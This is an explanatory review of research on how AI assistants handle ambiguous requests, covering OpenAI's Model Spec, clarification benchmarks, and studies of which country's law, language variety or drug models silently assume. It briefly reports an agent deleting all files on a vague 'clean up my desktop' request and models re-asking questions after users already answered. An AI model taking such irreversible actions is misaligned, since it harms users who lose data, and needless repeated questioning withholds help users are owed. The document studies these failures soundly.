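| Translating Python code into JavaScript, for a developer who wants only code | Write it for Node.js, one of the environments that run JavaScript, and say so in a comment | Asking where the code will run |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guessing that it is ibuprofen, or just refusing |

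The first two are the most useful because they are so similar. Each contains a name that several things share, but asking which one the user means is a mistake for Rochester and a good response for the Giants, probably because one Rochester is a much safer guess than any one team called the Giants. The bad answer about the Giants names San Francisco, which shows the user which team the model assumed. OpenAI still counts it as a mistake, so naming the assumption isn't always enough.

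In another example, a user wants to know what to ask a nurse before a procedure. The assistant should write "your nurse" instead of "her" so that it doesn't have to assume the nurse's gender. An assistant can't translate a letter this way, but it can often leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

"Translate this into Chinese" is most like the Rochester example, so the assistant should probably pick simplified characters and say so. The question about notice periods is like the Giants example, but with 190 possible teams. The grapefruit question has the same stakes as the blurry pill bottle, but the assistant can list the statins, whereas it couldn't list every pill that might be in the photo. OpenAI's caption for the Giants example allows a "comprehensive answer", which would be a covering answer. But the general list of responses doesn't include one, so a model that followed only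 the list might never consider it.

OpenAI doesn't specify how much ambiguity is too much or how large a downside is too large. It does rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If an assistant silently chooses an interpretation, the result is either the best outcome or the worst. If it states its assumption, the result is the second or the fourth, and if it asks a question that the user never answers, the result is the third. An assistant can't use the ranking to choose between these approaches without knowing how far apart the outcomes are and how likely each one is.

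The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For example, an assistant that remembers a user's prescription for simvastatin has good reason to assume the user means simvastatin when they mention only "statins".

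Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Rochester and Giants examples are better, since a model has to work out why they differ.

### When nobody can reply

The 2024 Spec had a setting called "interactive", which was on by default and made the assistant write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. Developers could turn it off when nobody would be there to answer a question, and the assistant then returned only the requested content.

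In the October 2025 version, the model has to work out the situation from the instructions. The developer who wants JavaScript is probably feeding the output straight into another program, and a question would break that program. The model can state its assumption in a code comment without breaking anything. Similarly, in translation, a program that needs only the Chinese text may still accept a file name or language tag that identifies the script.

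A wrong guess can do more damage when the assistant is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing replies. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI tells agents to be cautious when they aren't sure what the user wants, and to avoid harm they can't undo.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two further principles for agents, added in September 2025. An agent should agree with the user in advance on what it may do and keep side effects to a minimum. In an example from the October version, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for a single confirmation. This puts all the questions at the start, while the user is still there.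 OpenAI also warns that constant requests for approval can teach people to approve everything automatically. That would lower *s*, the chance in the decision rule that a user notices a wrong assumption.

Some uncertainty will remain after the user has left. OpenAI advises assistants to then make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in all the plausible situations. For an agent translating a product manual overnight, this could mean producing both scripts, since the extra version takes little effort and the user can delete it.

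OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that ambiguity causes more serious problems as models become more capable and act more independently. That makes sense, because a person can still catch a wrong answer in a chat before acting on it.

Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* is written for product designers, not for the model itself. It recommends that a system either ask or do less when it isn't sure of the user's goal. If a phone assistant doesn't know whether to call Bill G. or Bill C., a quick question can be less trouble than a call to the wrong Bill. "Do less" is close to Horvitz's earlier advice, and it works even when nobody can reply. Microsoft lets designers decide how much doubt is enough, and assumes that the system can measure its own doubt.

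### How common unclear requests are

Early work on the problem mostly measured how often people write unclear requests and whether models notice. In 2020, Min and colleagues released AmbigQA, a dataset built from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They found that more than half of the searches had several plausible answers. For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA provides rewritten versions with only one reading each, and their answers.

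That count covers any question with more than one plausible answer, including trivia questions that don't specify which version of a film is meant. It suggests that people often leave out something that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how many requests name a category like "statins".

CLAMBER, another benchmark from 2024, tested whether models could detect ambiguity and write a suitable clarifying question. It covered only a single turn, so it didn't test what models would do with the user's reply.

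### What models do by default

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognise ambiguity also act on it. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the programme had different dates in the US and the UK. The ambiguous questions had 2,460 rewritten versions, about 4.3 each.

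The researchers used ten models: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba. Each model had to answer the questions in one test and judge whether each question was ambiguous in another. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether each reply in the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply could contain more than one.

These are the results without any supporting text. The paper gives the version of the two Claude models as 3.5 in most places but 4.5 in one table, so they appear here without a version number.

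| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it answered | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
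| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 98.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 92.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 85.7% | 0.3% |

GPT-4.1 judged three-quarters of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on only two of the 575. Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it also did so on about 5.4% of the clear questions, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted its requests. Claude Sonnet was more selective, asking about 13 of the ambiguous questions and one of the clear ones.

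Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it, and suspect that training rewards direct answers. The second column of figures weakens the claim that models recognize ambiguity. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Even for Claude Sonnet, which separated the two kinds best, the difference was only about 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B barely separated them. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, most would have done so for a large share of the clear questions.

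The set-up also made the models unlikely to ask for clarification. The researchers told them to answer, and the questions were mostly trivia, where a wrong guess does little harm. By the decision rule, a quick answer would often have been the right choice. It matters more whether the models said which reading they had assumed. The figures show that the models rarely asked, but not how often they chose a reading without saying so, because the study counts silent choices, stated assumptions and answers covering several readings all as answers.

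These models would have had difficulty answering every reading of a question anyway, even after identifying them all. Claude Sonnet did best at answering the rewritten questions, and it got every version right for only 21.6% of the ambiguous items.

#### The effect of retrieved text

Many assistants search the web before they answer. To test the effect of extra text, Su and Cardie gave the models Wikipedia passages that came with each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But no model asked more clarifying questions about the ambiguous items when it had the passages, and most asked fewer. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Haiku's fell by half.

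The passages didn't help the models recognise ambiguity reliably either. With them, GPT-4o correctly labelled many more of the clear questions, but the share of ambiguous questions it recognised fell from 80% to 62%. The researchers think models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several.

This could easily happen with notice periods. A search for "how much notice must my employer give me" might return a British government page with a full and correct scale, but nothing on it to suggest that the user works in Germany.

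#### Ambiguity of scope

Su and Cardie also sorted models' explanations of ambiguity into types, such as "identity", where different people or things share a name, and "scope", where the question doesn't specify which part or level of something it means. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is a scope question because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

Compared with people, the models cited identity too often and scope much too rarely. Scope is the type closest to an underspecified category like "statins", where the user names a whole group but needs an answer about one part of it. The notice question fits better under "locale", the type for questions whose answer depends on the country or region.

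The comparison included only questions that a model had already correctly judged ambiguous, so it doesn't measure how many scope questions models miss. It does show that models tend to attribute ambiguity to shared names. A model that looks mainly for shared names would probably notice two cities called Rochester more easily than seven drugs called statins.

### What models do when they can choose to ask

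In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models had to decide at each turn of a conversation whether to ask a question or give an answer. Language models wrote some of the ambiguous requests, and others came from earlier datasets such as CLAMBER. After people removed the bad ones, 1,020 remained, 85 for each of 12 types of ambiguity. Each request became six short conversations, one for each of six kinds of simulated user, for a total of 6,120.

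Every opening request was ambiguous, so the right first move was to ask for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so 77.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B 87.4% of the time. In Su and Cardie's test, each model asked for clarification on only about 0.3% of ambiguous questions. The requests were different, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from the instructions. These models can ask, but they seldom do when the prompt just tells them to answer.

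Scores on scope were especially uneven. DeepSeek-V3 chose to ask 16.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 27.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each did so 85.9% of the time. The low scores aren't necessarily bad. The benchmark's example of a scope problem is "Tell me about quantum computing", and most people would be happy with an introduction. Like "What are statins?", it is a question about the category itself. Asking which aspect of quantum computing the user means would probably annoy them, even though the benchmark gives full marks for it.

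The type for missing locations better fits the question of whether assistants notice missing information. One example is "Tell me how to reach London", which an assistant can't usefully answer without knowing where the user is. Models' scores varied much less on this type, from 60% to 76.5%.

The six simulated users behaved very differently once the model had asked its question. Some gave a precise answer or refused to give one, and the model should then have answered the request. The others were vague, went off topic, contradicted themselves or got facts wrong, and the model should generally have asked again. These are the percentages of correct decisions after the user's first reply:

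| Simulated user | Right move | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 36.8% | 48.7% | 96.6% |
| Vague | Ask | 81.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 36.5% |
| Off topic | Ask | 89.1% | 96.1% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 69.9% | 93.7% | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 40.7% | 35.6% | 14.5% | 72.9% |
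| Average | | 72.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 57.9% |

The ten models' average scores ranged from 57.9% to 77.1%. For comparison, a model that always asked would score about 67%, because asking was the right move for four of the six users.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. Qwen2.5 7B fits that description well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made most of their mistakes by asking when they should have answered. Claude asked again in about 63% of cases where the user had just given a precise answer. Seven of the ten models also scored below 50% with users who refused to clarify. Getting a second question instead of a list would be a nuisance for someone who doesn't know which statin they take.

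The researchers also report that accuracy falls sharply as a conversation goes on. At least part of that fall seems to come from the scoring. For every model, the second-turn score is within a percentage point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average in the table above. We would expect this if a conversation counted as correct only when the model had made every decision correctly so far. Such a score can only fall with each turn, even if the model is no worse at later decisions.

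When models did ask, they asked better questions about concrete missing details than about a user's broader intentions or unstated preferences. This is encouraging for underspecified categories, because "Which statin do you take?" and "Which country do you work in?" are about concrete facts.

Luo and colleagues then built a system called ClarifyAgent, which runs the same model several times for each decision. Separate runs list what is missing, predict the type of user, track which gaps the user has filled, and choose the next move. This raised the average for Qwen2.5 7B from 57.9% to 88.0%, and for Llama 3.1 8B from 71.2% to 88.4%. With users who refused to clarify, the Llama model's score rose from 44.4% to 81.7%. Because the underlying models were unchanged, much of the problem seems to lie in how they approach the decision.

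An important limitation of the benchmark here is that, like much other research on clarification, it offers only two choices. A list of every statin would count as an answer and therefore as a mistake, even though it was the best response to the grapefruit question under the decision rule.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies are all from 2025 or earlier. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) has results for models from 2026. It measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec as a whole, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was at least 6.

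GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, 87%. Guo and Wolfe think most of this improvement is genuine, though the Spec has also changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The rule about clarifying questions is a small part of what these scores measure. There are fewer than three tests for each point on average, so even a separate score for that rule would be quite uncertain. The tests also leave out agents, for which a wrong assumption can do the most damage.

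Some gap between the rules and the models' behaviour is normal. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach models something else.

Product changes in 2026 have mostly aimed to reduce back-and-forth. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends. That should make answers easier to read, but a model could also learn to drop useful caveats, such as "assuming you take simvastatin." GPT-5.4 Thinking, released the same month, can show a plan before it answers, so the user can redirect it while it is still working. If the plan mentions simplified characters, someone writing to Taipei could correct the mistake before the translation is finished.

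According to Su and Cardie, Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots such as ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous requests unless the prompt told them to. The later models that Su and Cardie tested behaved much the same way. OpenAI's rules, meanwhile, have moved towards having models state their assumptions, so a newer model could follow them well and still ask very few questions. To find out whether a model follows the rules, researchers would need to count stated assumptions and answers that cover several interpretations separately from cases where the model silently picks one.

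## Which law, language or drug do they assume?

A model that answers an underspecified request without asking for clarification has to assume the missing detail. For legal questions, the country whose rules it applies depends largely on the language of the question. When people ask for text in a language with several varieties, models tend to use the variety most common in written text. There is much less evidence on which drug they assume.

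### Law

When a user asks about notice periods in English without naming a country, a model may use the language as a clue to where the user works. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Employment contract rules and termination protections". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

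Four of the seven models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message:

- no added system prompt
- an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely
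- an instruction to give only one answer, the model's single best response.

This produced 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator labelled each response by whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

Adding up the results for all seven models gives these rates:

| Condition | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another jurisdiction | Several compared | Generic |
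|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| No added prompt | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

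The 74.5% and 53.3% highlighted in the paper's abstract both come from the condition that demanded a single answer. That demand tripled the rate at which models assumed US law for English prompts, but hardly changed the rate at which they assumed Chinese law for Chinese prompts. So models default to Chinese law in Chinese even without the demand, while in English they usually compare jurisdictions or answer generically unless they have to choose one. When they did choose one for an English prompt with no added instruction, it was the US 83% of the time.

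Asking for a concise answer mainly led models to give generic answers instead of comparisons. Generic answers are shorter but less useful to someone who wants to know their rights. The models didn't choose the US much more often.

The developer's nationality made little difference. Averaged over the three conditions, American models used Chinese rules in about 49% of their answers to Chinese prompts, and Chinese models did so in about 51%. For English prompts, American models used US rules in 43% of answers and Chinese models in 39%. Individual models varied more, with GPT-5.4 using US rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. Under every condition, all seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese and US rules more often in English.

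By contrast, when Chinese models had to give a single answer in Chinese, their use of Chinese law fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, and their generic answers rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. A short definition is probably an easy way to give "only one answer" without choosing a country.

#### What the audit leaves open

Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language, because the translated prompts differ in wording and companies may add hidden instructions to their models. The prompts are also bare phrases in only two languages, and they aren't a representative sample of what people ask. The researchers suggest that English web text about American institutions and feedback from American annotators could both contribute to the US default, but they didn't test either explanation. They also didn't test whether users notice or act on an answer for the wrong country.

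The Chinese prompts are all in simplified characters, which point towards the mainland. One prompt also uses 行政复议 (administrative reconsideration), the name of a procedure in mainland law. A model that replies with mainland rules may be responding to the script and vocabulary as well as the language, and the audit can't show what someone writing in traditional characters would get.

The labels also don't separate silent choices from stated assumptions. An answer that begins "In the United States" gets the same label as one that tells the user to contact the IRS, the US tax agency, without naming the country. Clarifying questions have no separate label either. The 23.6% is therefore an upper limit on silent choices of US law in that condition, and the real figure may be much lower.

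#### Silent US defaults in real questions

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, used a stricter definition that comes closer to a silent choice. Their dataset contains 3,077 questions that people really put to chatbots, all in English. To decide whether an answer wrongly defaults to the US, a grader follows these steps:

1. Check the question for signs of a country, such as a US state, a foreign currency or the name of a public programme.
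2. If there are none, check whether the answer presents US agencies, dollar amounts, laws or professional standards as if they applied everywhere.
3. If it does, fail the answer, unless it prominently says that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

In one example, a person asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model listed the IRS, the Department of Agriculture and the Army Corps of Engineers. Another person asked for the easiest way to make money, and the model suggested Craigslist and DoorDash.

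These are the percentages of answers that failed. Factual questions have a single verifiable answer, while analytical ones need comparison, advice or judgement.

| Model | Factual, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no web search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
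| Llama 3.3 | 12.0% | not tested | 10.2% | not tested |

Searching the web roughly doubled Claude's failures and more than tripled GPT-5.4's on analytical questions, but it reduced Gemini's. Search can make the problem worse because, as with notice periods, the page it finds may cover only one country. The statistical tests checked only for reductions in failures, so they don't show whether the increases could be due to chance.

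The failure rates look low partly because many questions have the same answer everywhere. The dataset includes "Foods high in protein", for example, and under the rules, an answer passes if it is equally true in every country. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country.

The rates are also rough. Two people who applied the rules agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 even after discussing their disagreements. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The model that graded the answers matched the human labels in 83% of 31 test cases. With that many grading errors, a gap between 9% and 13% is weak evidence of a real difference.

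#### Do models know other countries' law?

A model might answer with US law because it assumes the user is American, or because it doesn't know any other law well enough. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know when the question names the jurisdiction. Its 6,149 questions cover contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in China, California and Germany, and it applies all three legal systems to the same facts. One example is a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may need a guardian's approval to be valid, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need the consent of the minor's legal representative.

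The researchers found that current models can often answer such questions correctly, so the US answers in the other two studies probably come more from an assumption than from ignorance. Even with the country named, models had trouble citing the right legal sources. They could also often pick the correct set of conclusions for the three jurisdictions and still fail to match each conclusion to its legal system.

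### Languages

A model that writes Brazilian Portuguese for someone in Lisbon may be assuming that the user wants it, or it may be bad at European Portuguese. The user can correct the assumption in a few words, but that won't help much if the model can't write European Portuguese. Researchers can tell which problem a model has by comparing what it writes when the prompt doesn't specify a variety with what it writes when the prompt does.

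#### Portuguese

*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 74 conversations on everyday subjects, with 203 user messages in all. Two language experts wrote them in Portuguese that could come from either Brazil or Portugal. Replies are hard to keep neutral because, for example, a bus is an "ônibus" in Brazil and an "autocarro" in Portugal.

Each model went through the conversations three times: with no instruction about the variety, with an instruction to use Brazilian Portuguese, and with an instruction to use European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). On a sample of 200 replies, its scores agreed with the experts' scores more closely than the two experts agreed with each other. These are the results for some of the 20 models:

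| Model | No instruction | Told to use Brazilian | Told to use European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Sabiá-4 (specialised for Brazil) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| AMALIA 9B (specialised for Portugal) | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

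Gemma 3 12B clearly defaults to Brazilian Portuguese, but it writes European Portuguese well when told to. Llama 3.1 8B also defaults to Brazilian Portuguese, and its replies were only about halfway between the two varieties even when it was explicitly told to write European Portuguese.

The larger, newer models scored near the middle when they had no instruction. This balance isn't necessarily better for users, who presumably want one variety or the other. An average near 50 could mean a model mixes the two within a reply, or switches between them from one reply to the next. Gemini scored its own replies, but two separate classifiers also put them near the middle, at 55.5 and 63.1.

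The default seems to come largely from a model's early training. Gervásio 8B's developers fine-tuned an existing Llama model for European Portuguese, but without an instruction it still scored only 12.7, almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B. AMALIA's developers also used European Portuguese in pretraining, the earlier and much larger training stage, and AMALIA was the only model with a clear European default.

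Models that started out weaker in European Portuguese tended to drift towards Brazilian Portuguese as the conversation went on, so a user in Lisbon might have to ask for European Portuguese more than once.

All these conversations were in Portuguese. Someone who types "Translate this into Portuguese" in English gives the model even less evidence of which variety they want. Translation systems have long defaulted to Brazilian Portuguese. *Neural Machine Translation into Language Varieties* (2018) gives an example in which Google Translate preferred Brazilian terms for refrigerators when the target language was just "Portuguese". *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, says it is challenging to get text free of Brazilian influence even when the input is in European Portuguese.

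#### Arabic

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, usually at school. People use the standard language mainly in formal settings, so it is a sensible default for a business letter but sounds odd in a chat between friends.

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries. They sent the models prompts in each dialect and, separately, asked in English for a reply in a named dialect. They scored each reply by multiplying two probabilities:

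score = P(the reply is in dialect) × P(the reply is from the right country)

A reply in pure Standard Arabic scores zero. When the researchers asked in English, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 13%, and it did so for only half of the dialects. Most of the failed replies were in Standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 conversational turns to get ChatGPT to write in Egyptian Arabic.

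This looks more like a default than a weakness. The models understood the dialects better than they produced them, but when they did write in dialect, the researchers found no noticeable loss of fluency. Unlike with an ordinary default, the user had already said which dialect they wanted. Asking a clarifying question doesn't help if the model then ignores the answer.

Some of the preference for Standard Arabic may come from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Cohere's Command models were better at staying in the user's dialect before this stage. This differs from the Portuguese results, where the default seemed to come mostly from pretraining.

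More recent results are better for at least one dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.91 out of 1 on an automatic dialect check when steered towards Egyptian Arabic, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68. Training a model mainly for Arabic, as ALLaM was, doesn't guarantee that it will reply in the user's dialect. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) found that ALLaM understood dialects reliably but tended to answer in Standard Arabic or a formal mixture. When users asked in the Najdi dialect about the weather in Riyadh, it often answered in English.

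One possible explanation is that models convert every dialect into Standard Arabic internally before they reply. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, looked for signs of this in five smaller and mostly older models. They compared the models' internal representations of the same sentences in 26 varieties of Arabic. If Standard Arabic were dominant, it should have received a larger share of the probability for words from other varieties. Instead, each variety received about 1/26, the share expected if none were dominant.

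So the default probably comes from somewhere else. Sallouh and colleagues suggest that models may default to Standard Arabic because of its large share of the training data, its standardized spelling or the preferences of human raters, but they did not test these explanations.

#### Chinese

The main study on Chinese doesn't show which script models would choose for "Translate this into Chinese", because the script of each question gave them a clue. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the names. A pineapple, for instance, is 菠萝 on the mainland and 鳳梨 in Taiwan. The researchers asked each question 15 times in each script.

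When prompted in traditional characters, the models gave the mainland word at least three times out of 15 for an average of 37.5 terms. When prompted in simplified characters, they gave the Taiwanese word that often for an average of only 4.4 terms. The models therefore sometimes defaulted to the mainland word even when the script pointed to Taiwan.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 identified the items about equally well in both scripts, so their errors were mainly in the words they used. But no condition in the study explicitly asked for the Taiwanese word, so it is hard to tell whether the errors reflect a default or a weakness. A weakness with some words is possible, because the ones the models missed were relatively rare even in collections of traditional-character text. Earlier translation systems clearly had this weakness. In *FRMT* (2022), most models came no closer to a Taiwanese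 reference translation when instructed to write for Taiwan than when they wrote for the mainland.

These vocabulary errors complicate the stated assumption that seemed best for the Chinese letter in the worked example. A translation "in traditional characters" can still contain mainland words, just as a letter with British spelling can still contain American words like "sidewalk" and "diaper". This is another reason to name the place instead of the script.

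Models don't favour the mainland in every task. Lyu and colleagues also asked them to choose an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, and most models picked Taiwanese names more often. A model's default in one task is therefore weak evidence about its default in another.

#### Kurdish

Kurdish has over 25 million speakers, according to *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities* (2023). Speakers of Kurmanji, the northern variety, mostly use the Latin alphabet in Turkey, while speakers of Sorani, the central variety, prefer a form of the Arabic script. Someone who reads one script may not be able to read the other.

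None of these studies measures which variety a model writes when someone asks for "Kurdish", and the indirect evidence is mixed. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found that the Latin alphabet appears to be models' default output script, which might favour Kurmanji. But *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) describes two large speech datasets, one covering both Kurmanji and Sorani and the other only Sorani.

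There is better evidence that models handle some varieties of Kurdish poorly. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) collected tests for 281 language varieties. When a model had to identify the topic of a text, its score was lowest in Sorani, or central Kurdish, at 19.4 out of 100. The highest score was 89.8, for a form of Chinese in traditional characters. The models tested were older and much smaller than today's assistants, so the gap may have narrowed. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) found that major multilingual benchmarks include northern and central Kurdish but not southern Kurdish. Even if an assistant asks which variety a user wants, it could be unable to respond in southern Kurdish.

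### Drugs

None of these studies tests which drug a model assumes when a question names only a class, such as statins. The closest is WildSEEK, where 760 of the 3,077 questions are about health. Ceron and colleagues analysed larger collections of user messages and found that about 9% of requests for information were about health, with drugs and medicines among the main subjects.

But WildSEEK checks only for an assumed country, and none of its criteria cover an assumed drug. An answer that cited the FDA as if it were everyone's regulator would fail, but one that assumed simvastatin without saying so would pass. One question in the dataset is whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin. If that person had asked about "antibiotics" instead, the answer would have depended on which antibiotic they meant.

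At least three defaults are plausible for statins. A model might assume the most commonly prescribed statin, assume the one best known for interacting with grapefruit, or assume no particular statin and apply one cautious rule to the whole class. The language of the question doesn't narrow this down, because someone who writes in English could be taking any of them.

Researchers could investigate this much as Wang and Suresh did for law. They could ask an assistant a question about the class, repeat it for each drug by name, and see which drug's answer matches the answer for the class. They would need several questions whose answers group the drugs differently, because more than one of these defaults would produce the answer "avoid it" to a question about grapefruit.

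### Who falls outside the default?

The evidence is uneven, but it allows a rough comparison:

| Category | Usual default | What seems to set it | Who falls outside it | Could they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | US rules in English, Chinese rules in Chinese | The language of the question | People who live outside the country that the model associates with their language | Often not, unless the answer names a country or an agency |
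| Portuguese | Brazilian, though some newer models are more balanced | Mostly the training text | Readers in Portugal | Yes, if they read the text themselves |
| Arabic | Standard Arabic, sometimes even against instructions | Possibly training data and post-training | Anyone who wants a dialect, and people who never learned the standard language well | Yes, if they read the text themselves |
| Chinese vocabulary | Mainland words | Probably the training text | Readers in Taiwan | Yes, if they read the text themselves |
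| Drugs | Unknown | Unknown | Anyone who takes a different drug from the one assumed | Only if the answer names the drug |

Readers can easily notice when an assistant has defaulted to the wrong language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) notes that a Cantonese speaker can easily tell written Cantonese from written Mandarin. With a translated letter, though, the reader who notices is often the recipient, after the letter has been sent.

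Legal defaults are harder to spot, because "four weeks' notice" looks the same whichever country's law it comes from. Even a currency symbol may not help, since Canada and the US both use the dollar sign. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI tax advice based on US rules. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes warning that chatbots apply the wrong country's law. These are anecdotes, but they show that a model can assume the wrong country's law even when people write in its strongest language.

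It is harder for a Chinese speaker who works in Germany to get an answer about German law. In Chinese, the models in the audit mostly gave Chinese or generic answers. Switching to English would have brought comparisons, generic answers and US law instead. With no added instruction, the models relied solely on some third jurisdiction for 1.2% of English prompts and 0.2% of Chinese ones, so neither language was likely to produce an answer about Germany alone. The person has to know that the country matters and name it.

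### Who pays when the default is wrong?

Defaults are useful because they give most people what they need straight away. If nine out of ten people who ask for Chinese want simplified characters, defaulting to simplified gives those nine a usable translation without making them answer a question or scroll past a second version. Using the language of the question as a clue also makes sense, up to a point. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese is probably more likely than the average user to need Chinese law, so a model that gave everyone US law would do worse for them.

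Wang and Suresh generally favour asking, but they acknowledge that frequent questions can also burden people the default doesn't fit, such as newcomers and international students who don't yet know the local terms.

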